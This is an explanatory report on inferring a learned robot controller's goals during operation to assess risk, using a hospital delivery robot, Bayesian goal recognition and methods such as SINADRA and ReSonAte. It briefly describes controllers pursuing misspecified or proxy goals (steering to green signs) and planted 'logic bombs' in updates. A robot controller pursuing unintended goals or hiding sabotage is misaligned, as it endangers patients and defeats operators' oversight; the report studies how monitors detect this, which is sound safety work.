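# Predicting a robot's goals during operation to assess its risk

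## What a robot's goals are and why risk is assessed during operation

Robot goal prediction means inferring, while a robot is operating, which outcome its actions are leading towards, and using that inference to judge how much harm the robot may do in the next seconds or minutes. It matters most when the robot's controller, the program that chooses each action from sensor data, is a trained neural network. Nobody writes such a program line by line, and the outcome it steers towards may differ from the task an operator gave it. Goal prediction combines two older practices. Safety engineers estimate how likely a machine is to hurt someone, and how badly, while researchers in goal recognition infer an agent's goal from the behaviour they have observed so far. Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur (2022) came close to combining the two in *A Paradigm for Safe Adaptation of Collaborating Robots*, which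 proposes simulating a robot's intended behaviour during operation, before the robot carries it out.

### Risk assessment before use

The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010) is the usual reference standard for machinery. It defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

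The designer of a wheeled robot that carries medicines and linen around a hospital first sets the machine's limits: which corridors it will use, what loads it will carry, how fast it will move, and who will be near it, including visitors who know nothing about robots. The designer then lists the hazards, such as a moving mass that can strike a leg or pin someone against a wall, and estimates the risk from each. If a risk is too high, the designer adds protective measures and repeats the assessment.

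In a draft revision of the standard, ISO (2025) breaks the probability of harm into how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often a hazardous event occurs, and how far anyone can avoid or limit the harm. The draft also fixes an order for the remedies. Designing the hazard out comes first; Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, gives the example of drives too weak for a robot arm to crush anyone. Guards and protective devices come second, and warnings and instructions last. For the delivery robot that might mean a low top speed, then a scanner that cuts the motors when something is close, then staff training. (The 2010 edition still stands. According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, a page kept by a software vendor, two drafts of the revision have failed and a third went out for comment in August 2026.)

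All this happens before the first delivery. The designer can reopen the assessment later, and the 2025 draft would require somebody to validate any remote software update that could affect safety. The estimate is static in the sense that it does not change between such occasions.

### What a learned controller changes

A static risk estimate is made before the robot operates, so it depends on a description of what the robot will do. An assessor can read a conventional program's code to see how it handles a corridor junction, but has only test results for a neural network with millions of weights. The robot may then encounter a junction unlike any in those tests.

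Cioroaica and colleagues also warn that engineers should expect an intelligent controller to give different outputs for the same inputs at different times. This is true of a controller that keeps learning during operation or has been replaced by an overnight update, but not of a frozen network with no random element. Intertek (2025), a testing company, nevertheless interprets European law as treating most machine-learning components, including frozen ones, as "self-evolving", on the grounds that behaviour acquired in training appears only in operation. This is one company's interpretation, and it conflates behaviour that changes with behaviour that nobody has mapped. Either problem is enough to make an advance estimate of risk unreliable.

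The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, applies from 20 January 2027. Its definitions article does not define "self-evolving". Annex III requires manufacturers to assess hazards from self-evolving behaviour, but only those that are foreseeable, when the machine goes on the market, as part of an intended evolution. ISO's companion guidance on machine learning (2021) also excludes systems designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects. The Regulation does forbid control systems to make a self-evolving machine "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space", but this duty falls on the manufacturer and does not help a ward manager who sees a robot turn into an unfamiliar passage tell whether it is complying at that moment. In *Embodied AI*, a policy analysis, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) found the existing rules on monitoring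 robots after deployment unclear or limited, and they listed misspecified goals among the possible causes of accidental injury.

Suppose the delivery robot has used the main corridor for months and one day takes a service passage. It may have learned that the main corridor is crowded at noon, or its scanner may have slipped out of alignment. Somebody may also have hidden code in last month's update that stayed inactive until today. Cioroaica and colleagues give such "logic bombs" particular attention, and wrote in 2022 that no engineering solution could yet tell a trustworthy adaptation from a failure caused by planted faults. An alarm that sounds at every change in routine would not distinguish between these cases, so it would go off even when the robot had found a better route. For patients, the danger depends on where the robot goes next. A fault and an act of sabotage that both send it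 into the wrong room pose the same immediate danger, even if they require different repairs.

This is the case for dynamic risk assessment, which repeats the estimate during operation using current data. The argument applies even to systems without a learned controller. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (2023) gives the example of an attack on a vehicle's satellite positioning, which deserves a different risk level in a parking lot than on a highway, even though the vehicle and the attack are the same. *Risk Structures* (2019) applies the point to robots. Under its approach, engineers fill in the risk tables at design time, but the robot has to keep judging the risk that comes from its past and planned behaviour. Dynamic methods also tend to build on static assessments. *ReSonAte* (2021), for instance, is a framework that takes the hazard analysis from the design stage and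 adjusts the hazard rates using live readings of conditions such as weather and traffic.

In *Concept*, Grimmeisen, Sautter and Morozov (2024) describe a pipeline for assessing the risk of AI-controlled robots, which doesn't yet involve goals and has no reported results so far. For a simulated arm that moves a test tube, the pipeline labels each stretch of motion with a skill such as "pick" or "carry" and computes the probability that the components in use will fail during that skill. They say it deals mainly with hardware failure. If every motor works but the arm carries the tube to the wrong bench, the computed risk will be about the same as if it had carried the tube to the right one.

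Goal prediction is useful for risks that fixed safety measures don't remove. The ISO draft advises putting resources into reducing risk rather than pursuing absolute precision in estimating it. That advice is sound where the hospital can simply lock the treatment room, and a scanner that stops the wheels protects a bystander wherever the robot is going. But staff may need the door open, and the robot can do harm in that room at a permitted speed without touching anyone, for example by carrying contamination into a sterile procedure.

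### Task, goal, plan, action and trajectory

A robot's goal can differ from its assigned task. The delivery robot's assigned task is what the operator told it to do: return a box of unused medicines to the pharmacy. (In ISO 12100, "task" means an activity that people perform on or near the machine.) The robot's goal is the outcome that best explains and predicts its actions. Ideally, this is the arrival of the box at the pharmacy, but the definition does not guarantee it.

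A plan is a course of action for reaching the goal, such as going along the corridor, turning left at the junction, passing through the double doors and docking at the hatch. The next action is much smaller, perhaps a command to turn the wheels a few degrees left over the next tenth of a second. The trajectory is the resulting path through space and time, which an observer can record as a list of timed positions.

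A robot may change its plan and trajectory without changing its goal, for example when a bed blocks the corridor. Two robots with different goals may also follow identical paths for most of a journey because their routes share a corridor. An unusual trajectory is therefore only weak evidence of an unusual goal, and a normal trajectory doesn't prove that the goal is normal. The European Union requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt self-evolving machines so that they communicate their planned actions to operators, including what they are going to do "and why". The reason for an action is the machine's goal, which is much harder to check against a recording than its plan.

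### What it means to give a controller a goal

Saying that a network of weights has a goal can be more than a figure of speech, on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. One can work from its material state and the laws of physics (the physical stance), or assume that it will do what its makers designed it to do (the design stance). One can also treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly (the intentional stance). Dennett held that if this last method predicts a system reliably, the system has those wants in the only sense that matters, and he counted even a thermostat as a minimal case.

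A conventional risk assessment relies largely on the design stance. The assessor asks what the machine does when it works as designed, then what happens when a part fails. Training produces a learned controller without producing a design that the assessor can consult. This is a good practical reason to try the intentional stance on a robot, which doesn't require taking a view on whether the robot has a mind.

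Other philosophers set a stricter condition. On the representational theory that Jerry Fodor defended, a system has a goal only if one of its internal states represents the outcome and helps to cause the behaviour. Suppose the pharmacy always had a green sign over its hatch during training, and the controller learned to steer towards green signs. Every delivery succeeds, and "its goal is the pharmacy" predicts all of them, until somebody hangs a green sign outside the treatment room and the robot goes there by mistake. A follower of Dennett will say that "reach the green sign" was the better description, since it accounts for both the earlier deliveries and the mistake. A follower of Fodor will say that the robot never had the pharmacy as its goal, because none of its internal states represented the pharmacy.

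Both views can explain the mistake after it happens, but they differ over what would have exposed the problem in time. On the predictive view, it would have been more varied observation of the robot, and on the representational view, an examination of the network's internals. The representational claim is stronger, and if true, it supports predictions about conditions that nobody has tried. The predictive claim requires less evidence and is enough to judge where the robot is heading now. This report uses "goal" in the predictive sense, so a description of the robot's goal that fits every past delivery may still fail when the signs change.

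Even in this modest sense, a goal has to help an observer predict what the robot will do after an interruption, which extrapolating from its last ten positions cannot do. If a dragging wheel pulls the robot to the right, its path may point at the treatment room for a while, but the controller will keep correcting to the left. If the treatment room is the goal, the robot will go round an obstacle to get there.

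### Predicting robots and predicting people

Researchers more often study how a robot can predict what the people around it are about to do than how to predict the robot's own goals. In *Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment*, Ong, Quieta and Basura (2020) built a model for a simulated hospital in which human players steered a nurse through changing duties and emergencies. The model keeps a probability for each possible intention, updates it as the nurse moves, and uses the result to forecast the nurse's path so that a robot could plan around it. Ong and colleagues describe its performance as excellent, but they tested it in a simulation, and it inferred the intentions of people rather than robots.

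The method used to infer the nurse's goals also applies to a robot, because it needs a list of candidate goals, a record of behaviour, and a model of how an agent with each goal would probably act. However, its accuracy with people does not carry over to robots. A model of human movement can be based on habits that people share, whereas a learned controller may take routes no person would take, for reasons no person would have, and an update can suddenly change how it behaves.

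However, engineers can study a robot in ways they cannot study a nurse. They can read the instruction the robot received, record its internal signals, and run a copy of its controller in simulation to see what it does. Research on predicting people has no real equivalent of the methods that depend on this access. The predictions also serve different purposes, since a robot that predicts a nurse's path adjusts its own movements, while a hospital that predicts a robot's path may stop the robot.

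### Three destinations at a junction

The delivery robot is now approaching a corridor junction with its box of medicines. A separate monitoring program receives its position and heading and holds a map of the floor. It considers three candidate goals: the pharmacy (A), the laundry (B) and a treatment room that the robot should not enter (C). Before the robot reaches the junction the monitor gives them these probabilities:

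| Candidate goal | Starting probability |
|---|---|
| A: pharmacy | 80% |
| B: laundry | 18% |
| C: treatment room | 2% |

The numbers are invented for illustration. The pharmacy gets most of the probability because it is the assigned task. The laundry is a permitted destination that the robot serves on other runs, so going there now would do little more than waste time. The 2% covers everything that might send the robot into the treatment room, from a mislabelled map to a malicious update. It would be alarming as a real frequency, because a robot that passed the junction fifty times a day would head for the treatment room about once a day. The three probabilities add up to 100%, which assumes that the robot's goal is one of these three destinations.

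All three routes share the corridor up to the junction, so the robot's progress along it gives the monitor no evidence of which destination is the goal. When the robot turns at the junction, the monitor revises the probability of each goal. Each destination has its own likely harm, so the monitor also updates its estimate of risk, then uses it to decide whether to let the robot continue, slow it, stop it or call a member of staff. Over many deliveries, the hospital can compare the monitor's predictions with what the robot did to judge whether to rely on the robot more or less. An error at one step carries through to the later ones, however carefully those are worked out. For example, if serious harm is possible only in the treatment room and the monitor gives that goal a probability of 2% when the evidence warrants 20%, it will understate the risk of serious harm tenfold.

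## Turning predicted goals into a risk estimate

Once a monitor has a probability for each candidate goal, it can turn those probabilities into a risk estimate by multiplying and adding:

Risk = Σ [ P(goal) × P(harm if the robot pursues that goal in the present situation) × severity of that harm ]

Σ means that the products for all the candidate goals are added together. The formula is the ISO definition of risk with the probability split into two parts, where the robot is going and what is likely to happen if it goes there. *A survey on motion prediction and risk assessment for intelligent vehicles* (Lefèvre, Vasquez and Laugier, 2014) divides the corresponding problem for cars in much the same way, into predicting how the traffic will develop and assessing how dangerous that future would be.

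Summing risk over the candidate goals is correct only if the goals are mutually exclusive and cover everything the robot might be pursuing. The harm probabilities must also cover the same period, such as the rest of the run. Otherwise, a short trip will look safer than a long one merely because the monitor counted harm over a shorter period. If one goal could lead to several kinds of harm, such as a bruise and an infection, each needs its own probability and severity.

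### The risk at the junction

Suppose the hospital gives every harm a severity of 1, so the risk equals the probability that the robot's current run harms somebody. Suppose also that 1 in 100,000 runs to the pharmacy (A) or the laundry (B) harms somebody, compared with 200 in 100,000 runs into the treatment room (C). The robot then turns, and comparing its path with the routes to the three destinations raises the probability that it is heading for C from 2% to 15.9%. All these numbers are invented.

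| Candidate goal | Probability of harm | Goal probability before the turn | Share of risk before | Goal probability after the turn | Share of risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.00001 | 98% | 0.0000098 | 84.1% | 0.0000084 |
| C | 0.002 | 2% | 0.0000400 | 15.9% | 0.0003180 |
| Total | | 100% | about 0.00005 | 100% | about 0.00033 |

The risk has risen about six and a half times, from one harmful run in 20,000 before the turn to one in 3,000 after it. The treatment room (C) is still an unlikely destination, so a monitor that displayed only the most probable goal would show a permitted one both times. But C accounts for 80% of the risk before the turn and 97% after it, because a run there is 200 times as likely to harm somebody as a run to a permitted goal.

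A simpler rule ignores the goal probabilities and always assumes the goal is C. Its estimate is 0.002 on every run, about 40 times the first figure in the table and six times the second. The hospital would therefore have to stop either every delivery or none, depending on whether it accepts a risk of 0.002. In *SINADRA*, Reich and Trapp (2020) similarly say that worst-case assumptions at the design stage limit the performance of automated vehicles. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) also give better performance as the main goal of assessing risk during operation.

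So much of this research aims to restore speed and freedom that robots lost to caution, and with a learned controller, any such gain for the hospital depends on accurate goal probabilities. The worst-case rule doesn't use those probabilities, and it is the better rule where caution hinders the robot little, such as when it slows down for a few seconds outside an open treatment-room door. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) makes a similar choice about robot failures. It assumes that they are inevitable and undetectable, and concentrates on limiting the damage without estimating how probable they are.

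Updating the goal probabilities doesn't by itself make the hospital safer. If the probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match observed frequencies, then increases in estimated risk at the junction on some runs balance decreases on others. The average stays at 0.00005 per run, or about one harm every 400 days at fifty runs a day. The updates show which runs are riskier, and the total risk falls only if somebody slows or stops the robot on those runs.

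### Where the terms come from

Goal recognition supplies the goal probability, which is the term that changes as the robot moves. The hospital can check it fairly easily because staff can see where nearly every run ends.

The probability of harm comes from the hazard analysis, simulation and incident records, and it has to fit the present situation. In *GuardianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that control robots, an annotator receives an instruction, an image of the scene and a claimed hazard. The annotator checks the claim against the image, then scores the likelihood and severity of harm from 1 to 5, assuming the robot carries out the instruction. A likelihood of 3 means the action could plausibly trigger an accident in a scene that is fairly stable for now, and 5 means harm is unavoidable once the robot acts. These scores can rank scenes by danger, but they shouldn't be used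 in the formula without conversion, because a score of 4 doesn't mean harm is twice as likely as at a score of 2.

Risk also depends on the robot's own condition. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) examines how well a model can rank terrains by hazard for damaged robots on two legged platforms, the Go2 and the H1. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. Predictions based on the average damaged robot scored 0.67 on the Go2 and 0.75 on the H1. After two short test movements chosen to reveal the damage, the scores rose to 0.87 and 0.86. Trying every hazard four times gave a similar ranking but caused 16 to 18 falls per robot, compared with fewer than 0.1 during the test movements. Similarly, a delivery robot with a dragging wheel might make a couple of trial turns in an empty corridor before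 the monitor relies on harm figures from healthy robots.

Engineers can often use physics to estimate severity. *CRA* (2026), a method for robots that navigate by camera and laser scanner, estimates severity from mass and relative motion for a moving object, and from mass and possible drop for an object at a height. It treats contact and heat separately, and gives a gas burner a higher risk score than a steaming pot. *Failing Gracefully* bases severity on both the object and the part of the robot that might hit it. Spilt hot coffee, for example, does more damage than spilt iced water. But a robot that contaminates a sterile procedure would score low on mass and motion, so a person has to judge how severe that is.

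The probability of harm is usually the hardest term to estimate, especially for the forbidden goal, which contributes most of the risk. Robots rarely go there, so there is almost no data. By a standard statistical rule, if a robot enters the treatment room *n* times without harming anyone, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the probability of harm is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is no higher than 2 in 1,000 would take 1,500 harmless entries, or about four years at one a day, and no hospital would allow the experiment. Yet a tenfold error in this probability changes the risk estimate more than seeing the robot turn did. If the true figure for C is 2 in 10,000, the risk after the turn is about 0.00004, which is lower than the table's figure from before the turn. If it is 2 in 100, the risk is about 0.0032.

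Incident records can slowly improve this term. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which uses taxiing aircraft as its example, distinguishes assessing risk during a mission from revising the underlying risk figures between missions. For the hospital, goal probabilities would be updated during a mission and harm probabilities mostly between missions. The paper's prototype carries only the average value of each quantity through the calculation. For a sum of products, this gives the correct average risk if errors in the terms are independent, but it hides the range. A displayed risk of 0.00033 doesn't show whether the harm figure came from thousands of trials or from one engineer's guess.

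### SINADRA: from intentions to trajectories

Much like the formula, SINADRA (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment) assigns probabilities to intentions and derives a risk from them. Reich, Wellstein and colleagues released it as an open-source program with four steps in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2021). The steps are easiest to follow with the example of an automated car driving behind another vehicle towards a pedestrian crossing.

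The program first identifies the class of situation, here following a vehicle towards a crossing, so that it can consider the intentions and causes that matter there. It then computes the probability of each intention, such as braking hard or driving on, with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which every variable has a table of probabilities given its causes. SINADRA's network includes causes that come before any change of motion, so a pedestrian waiting at the kerb can raise the probability that the vehicle in front will brake, even while that vehicle is still travelling at full speed. Many other methods predict what a vehicle will do only from its position and speed.

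The third step turns the intentions into a probability distribution over trajectories, the paths and speeds that the vehicle in front may follow. SINADRA then uses this distribution to estimate the risk to the automated car behind. The published demonstration, in the driving simulator CARLA, estimated the risk from a front vehicle's braking. SINADRA therefore inferred the intentions of another road user, not the goals of the automated car.

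The same four steps could in principle be applied to the robot's own intentions. For the delivery robot, the intentions would be the three destinations. The causes would include the operator's instruction, the noon crowd in the main corridor and last night's software update, and the trajectories would run past particular beds and doors. The probability tables in the second step would be hard to fill in. Engineers know a fair amount about why drivers brake, and Reich and Trapp outline a process for building and assuring networks of such tables for different operating conditions. But nobody knows as much about why a particular neural network turns left at a junction. Engineers would have to estimate the tables by running the controller many times in simulation, and the tables would be out of date after the next update.

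SINADRA has also been used in drones as well as cars. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) combines it with several other monitors for search and rescue after disasters. When a drone's person detector is uncertain, SINADRA estimates the risk that the search has missed somebody. The drone searches the area again immediately if the risk is high, and goes on to its next task if it is low. The paper reports a search accuracy of 99.8% for the combined system, so it is unclear how much SINADRA contributed. Here again, the risk estimate concerns what the drone may have overlooked rather than the drone's goal.

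### Accident chains, risk regions and skills

*ReSonAte* works backwards from accidents. Its basic tool is the bow-tie diagram, which has threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle and consequences on the right. Between them stand barriers, the measures that may break the chain. In its main example the threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and a vehicle in the way. The first barrier is the car's neural network, which should slow down in time. If it fails, the car approaches the obstacle too fast, which is the loss of control. Automatic emergency braking is the last barrier before a collision. For each threat,

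Collisions per minute = threats per minute × P(neural network fails to slow the car) × P(emergency braking fails)

and the program adds the results for the two threats. Its inputs are the faults present in the car, the weather and the readings of monitors, such as a detector of blurred camera images. These inputs change the probabilities in the product. Emergency braking, for instance, worked in about 83% of cases in little or no rain and never when the radar had failed. If the car approached obstacles too fast once a minute, a radar failure would therefore raise the estimate from about 0.17 collisions a minute to 1.

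The researchers tested *ReSonAte* in 608 simulated runs with bad weather and camera faults, in which the car averaged 0.83 collisions a minute. The changing estimate fitted the collision counts clearly better than a single fixed rate, even though the fixed rate had the advantage of being calculated from those same counts. The estimates were too high in the worst conditions. Across all the runs, each additional predicted collision corresponded to about half an additional observed collision, compared with 0.85 in runs where the prediction was at most one a minute. In a smaller simulated test on an underwater vehicle, the estimated likelihood of collision rose to 0.25 when a thruster weakened and fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. The researchers had not yet validated the underwater estimates over many runs.

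The car in the tests crashed almost every minute, which gave the researchers plenty of accident data. They point out that a mature product has accidents only under rare combinations of conditions, which random sampling would seldom produce, and they propose guided sampling as future work. They tested nothing close to a harm rate as low as 1 in 100,000.

*ReSonAte* has no variable for the car's goal, but adding one would be simple. When the state of the system is uncertain, *ReSonAte*'s general equations add up the results for each possible state, weighted by that state's probability. The goal could be part of the state, weighted by the goal probability. The sum would then be the formula at the start of this section, with a bow-tie diagram supplying the probability of harm for each destination. *ReSonAte* also puts each event into a severity class, and engineers set a maximum acceptable rate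 for each class, so nobody has to put different harms, such as bruises and infections, on a single numerical scale. It cannot yet adjust severity during operation.

*ReSonAte* multiplies the barriers' failure probabilities, which assumes that no single cause can disable two of them. That assumption would be risky for the delivery robot. If the robot's scanner has slipped out of alignment, the robot may both take the wrong passage and fail to notice the person standing there. A wrong turn is then evidence that the barrier has failed too, and a harm estimate that assumes a working scanner will be too low.

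Estimating risk first requires deciding which states count as dangerous. Mario Gleirscher's *Risk Structures* offers a formal language for this. It describes the robot and its surroundings in one model and places a second, simpler model of risk factors on top. Each risk factor divides the possible states into safe, risky and unlabelled regions. An endangerment is an event that takes the robot into a risky region, and a mitigation is an event that takes it out. Engineers describe the hazards and how they depend on each other, which produces a structured model of danger that a robot could consult while it works.

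In one of Gleirscher's examples, a car airbag may go off when it shouldn't or fail to go off when it should, and the consequences depend on the situation. A false release can startle a human driver into losing control, but in autonomous driving only the shock of the bag remains. In the hospital, "heading for the treatment room", "door open" and "patient undergoing a procedure" would be separate risk factors, and the staff should worry when they occur together. Gleirscher supports the framework with proofs and worked examples but hasn't tested it on a robot. It is qualitative so far, although he suggests that intervals of severity could later give a range for the expected risk instead of a single figure.

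The unlabelled region is the difficult part for a learned controller. Gleirscher takes what he calls a permissive approach, in which analysts shrink the safe region as they identify dangerous states. The opposite approach starts by treating every state as unsafe and expands the safe region, which he considers too restrictive in some cases. He may well be right about conventional machines. But a neural network may pursue a goal that nobody listed, and under the permissive approach the states leading to that goal are not marked as dangerous until somebody thinks of them.

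Grimmeisen and colleagues' pipeline detects the robot arm's skills from the recorded positions and speeds of its joints. For each of the four skills in the test-tube job (move, pick, carry and place), it would build a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine. A skill fails if any active motor it needs fails, or if a component and its backup both fail. A Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities, links the skills in order and includes a possible transition from each to failure. If each skill failed once in 1,000 times, the whole job would fail about four times in 1,000.

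Experts must enter the component failure rates by hand. The pipeline, though still untested, could supply part of the probability of harm, since different goals need different skills and put different loads on the motors. Grimmeisen and colleagues are also working on an extension to software risks. It would use language models to suggest ways the system might fail, then inject faults to see which events lead to those failures.

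### Comparing intention with expectation

Another approach avoids the probability of harm altogether. *Risk Assessment at Road Intersections* proposed it in 2012, and Lefèvre, Laugier and Ibañez-Guzmán (2013), in *Intention-Aware Risk Estimation for General Traffic Situations, and Application to Intersection Safety*, worked it out in full. They define risk as the probability that what a driver intends differs from what the situation requires:

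Risk = P(intention ≠ expectation, given the measurements so far)

At a junction without traffic lights, the intention and the expectation are each either "go" or "stop". Danger arises when a driver intends to go but the situation requires a stop.

To estimate whether a driver is expected to stop at a give-way sign, the program projects every car forward at constant speed and calculates how long the driver has before the next car with priority arrives. It then looks up how likely drivers are to consider that gap too short. Lefèvre and colleagues used statistics on the gaps drivers accept because French traffic law contains no formula for an adequate one. The program infers whether the driver intends to stop by comparing the car's position and speed with the typical profiles of cars that stop and cars that don't. If the driver's last estimated intention matches what is now required, the program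 assigns a 90% probability that the driver will keep complying, a figure the researchers set by hand. It issues a warning when the probability of a dangerous mismatch between intended and expected behavior exceeds 0.3 for any car.

In simulation, the program detected all 240 collisions in advance and raised no alarm in 240 harmless versions of the same scenarios. Every warning came at least 0.6 seconds before impact, and 80% came at least two seconds before. The program recognised the danger about a second earlier when a driver ran a stop sign than when a driver stopped and then pulled out in front of somebody, because a driver who isn't going to stop doesn't slow down beforehand. Lefèvre and colleagues also ran 110 trials with real cars, telling six drivers to drive in ways that felt dangerous or safe. In all 90 dangerous trials, the warning came early enough for the driver to avoid a collision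 by braking, and the 20 safe trials produced no false alarms. This is better evidence than most methods in this field have. Still, the drivers were acting out their mistakes, and 20 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 14%.

For the delivery robot, the result depends on which destinations count as expected. If only the pharmacy does, the probability of a mismatch before the turn is 20%, and 18 points of that come from the harmless laundry. If any permitted destination does, the probability of a mismatch is the probability of C, which rises from 2% to 15.9%. Neither result depends on whether the treatment room is empty or a surgeon is working in it. The road version has the same limitation at stop signs. Its model requires every approaching car to stop whether or not anyone is coming, so a driver who ignores the sign on an empty road can score as high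 as one who ignores it in front of a lorry. The method can also miss danger when the robot does what is expected, for example when its assigned route leads through spilt solvent and nobody has updated the expectation.

Comparing the robot's intention with expectation does not require harm figures, which are the hardest numbers to obtain. A hospital can say with confidence that the robot must not enter the treatment room long before it knows how often an entry would hurt somebody. This makes the comparison more dependable for triggering a first alert. The full formula is more useful for the next decision, because it can distinguish a wrong turn towards the laundry from one towards an operation in progress.

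### When goals add information beyond the next few seconds

Many safety systems assess risk without predicting goals, by projecting the present motion forward and checking whether it ends in a collision. Lefèvre and colleagues note that such purely physical predictions work only in the short term, and that reasoning about manoeuvres allows prediction further ahead. Schneider and colleagues add that physical measures such as the time left before collision leave out what is known about how agents react to each other.

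If the probability and severity of harm are the same for every candidate goal, the goal probabilities drop out of the formula because they add up to 1, so predicting the goal doesn't change the risk estimate. This happens when a visitor steps in front of the delivery robot in the shared corridor, and the monitor should leave stopping the robot to the scanner that cuts the motors.

Predicting goals becomes useful when the routes to different goals separate well before the harm would occur. Suppose the treatment-room door is 30 metres past the junction and the robot travels at one metre per second. *CRA* uses a five-second forecast, which would include the doorway only once the robot is five metres away. The estimated probability that the robot is heading for the treatment room can rise at the turn, 25 seconds earlier. The extra time is of little use for cutting the motors, which is almost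 instant, but it may be enough for a nurse to reach the door.

Predicted goals also matter when the danger depends on conditions at the destination. If the procedure ends and the treatment room empties, the probability of harm there might fall from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The total risk would then fall from 0.00033 to 0.00001. A projection of the robot's motion could not reflect this change, because its speed and direction would stay the same.

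Some dangers, such as a loosening load or an overheating motor, do not depend on the robot's goal. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) describes a framework for humanoid robots that estimates the probability of an accident from precursors, which are warning events the robot recognises in its live sensor data. The framework does not infer what the robot is trying to do. In the formula, a loose load would raise the probability of harm for all three destinations, so the hospital would have reason to stop the robot even if it were certainly going to the pharmacy.

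## Inferring a goal by comparing actions with plans

The rise from 2% to 15.9% at the junction comes from treating an action as evidence for the goals it serves efficiently. Turning into the passage to the treatment room is efficient for a robot going there, but would waste time for one going to the pharmacy. The monitor can therefore work out the most efficient route to each candidate goal, compare it with what the robot has done, and shift probability towards the goals that fit those actions. This requires a map and a record of the robot's positions, but no access to its controller.

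### Updating the probabilities at the junction

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / Σ [ P(actions | goal) × P(goal) ]

P(goal) is the starting probability. P(actions | goal), the likelihood, is how probable the observed actions would be if the robot had that goal. The sum runs over all the candidate goals and makes the results add up to 100%. The likelihood requires a model of how a robot with a given goal behaves, and a common choice is

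P(actions | goal) ∝ exp(−β × detour)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The detour is the cost of the path so far plus the cheapest way on to the goal, minus the cost of the cheapest path to that goal from the start. The number β (beta) expresses how efficiently the monitor assumes the robot acts.

The delivery robot has now turned at the junction and gone three metres into the service passage. To reach the pharmacy (A) it would have to come back, so its detour for that goal is six metres. It could still reach the laundry (B) through the passage by a route two metres longer than the usual one. It is on the shortest route to the treatment room (C), so that detour is zero. With β at 0.5 per metre, the update is:

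| Candidate goal | Starting probability | Detour | exp(−0.5 × detour) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pharmacy | 80% | 6 m | 0.050 | 0.0398 | 31.6% |
| B: laundry | 18% | 2 m | 0.368 | 0.0662 | 52.5% |
| C: treatment room | 2% | 0 m | 1 | 0.0200 | 15.9% |

Each goal's new probability is its product divided by 0.126, the sum of the three products. Before the turn, the pharmacy was 40 times as probable as the treatment room, and now it is twice as probable. The laundry is now the most probable goal because its starting probability was moderate and its detour is small.

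At this value of β, each extra metre cuts the likelihood by about 39%. Other values of β lead to very different conclusions from the same turn. The last column uses the invented harm figures from the previous section.

| β per metre | A | B | C | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 72.4% | 24.3% | 3.3% | 0.00008 |
| 0.5 | 31.6% | 52.5% | 15.9% | 0.00033 |
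| 1 | 4.3% | 52.6% | 43.2% | 0.00087 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 14.1% | 85.8% | 0.0017 |

With β at zero, the robot's movements don't change the monitor's estimate of its goal. Raising β from 0.1 to 2 increases the estimated risk more than twentyfold for the same movements. The hospital can estimate β by checking how much the robot usually wanders on past runs whose destinations staff know. But nearly all those runs ended at the pharmacy or the laundry. A learned controller that drives directly to familiar places may drive quite differently towards an unfamiliar one, so the β for a run to the treatment room remains largely a guess.

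Another weakness of the formula is that only the differences between detours affect the probabilities. Detours of 30, 26 and 24 metres would produce the same three percentages as 6, 2 and 0, including a 52.5% chance of the laundry, even though the robot in the first case is making no sensible progress towards any of the destinations. The monitor should display the smallest detour next to the probabilities, since a large one suggests that the robot is lost or that its goal is missing from the list.

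As the robot moves, the monitor recalculates each detour for the whole path and uses it to update the starting probabilities. Updating the latest probabilities instead would count the same turn again at every step.

### Plan recognition as planning

For a robot in a corridor, the lowest-cost path is the shortest one. Many tasks also involve picking things up, opening doors or doing jobs in a certain order, so the lowest-cost way to reach a goal is a plan, or sequence of actions. Older recognisers compared the observed actions with a plan library, a prepared collection of ways to reach each goal. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner, a program that searches for a low-cost sequence of actions leading to a given goal. The planner needs a description of the starting situation and the available actions, including what each action requires,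 changes and costs. Such descriptions are at least as general as plan libraries, because *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) showed that a program can translate the libraries into them.

Their 2009 method keeps a candidate goal only if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the same order, possibly with other actions between them. At the junction, this rule would eliminate the pharmacy and the laundry and leave only the treatment room, even if the robot had pulled into the passage just to let a bed go by. The rule assumes a perfectly efficient agent, as the exponential formula does in the limit as β goes to infinity.

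A year later Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with probabilities. For each goal their method computes two costs, that of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and that of the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, then

P(actions | goal) / P(not those actions | goal) = exp(−β × Δ)

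and so P(actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ)). Bayes' rule does the rest. Getting an ordinary planner to include the observations, or to avoid them, takes a small trick. The method attaches a marker to each observed action, which becomes true only if the earlier observed actions have already happened. Asking the planner for "the goal, with the last marker true" then yields the first cost, and asking for "the goal, with the last marker false" yields the second.

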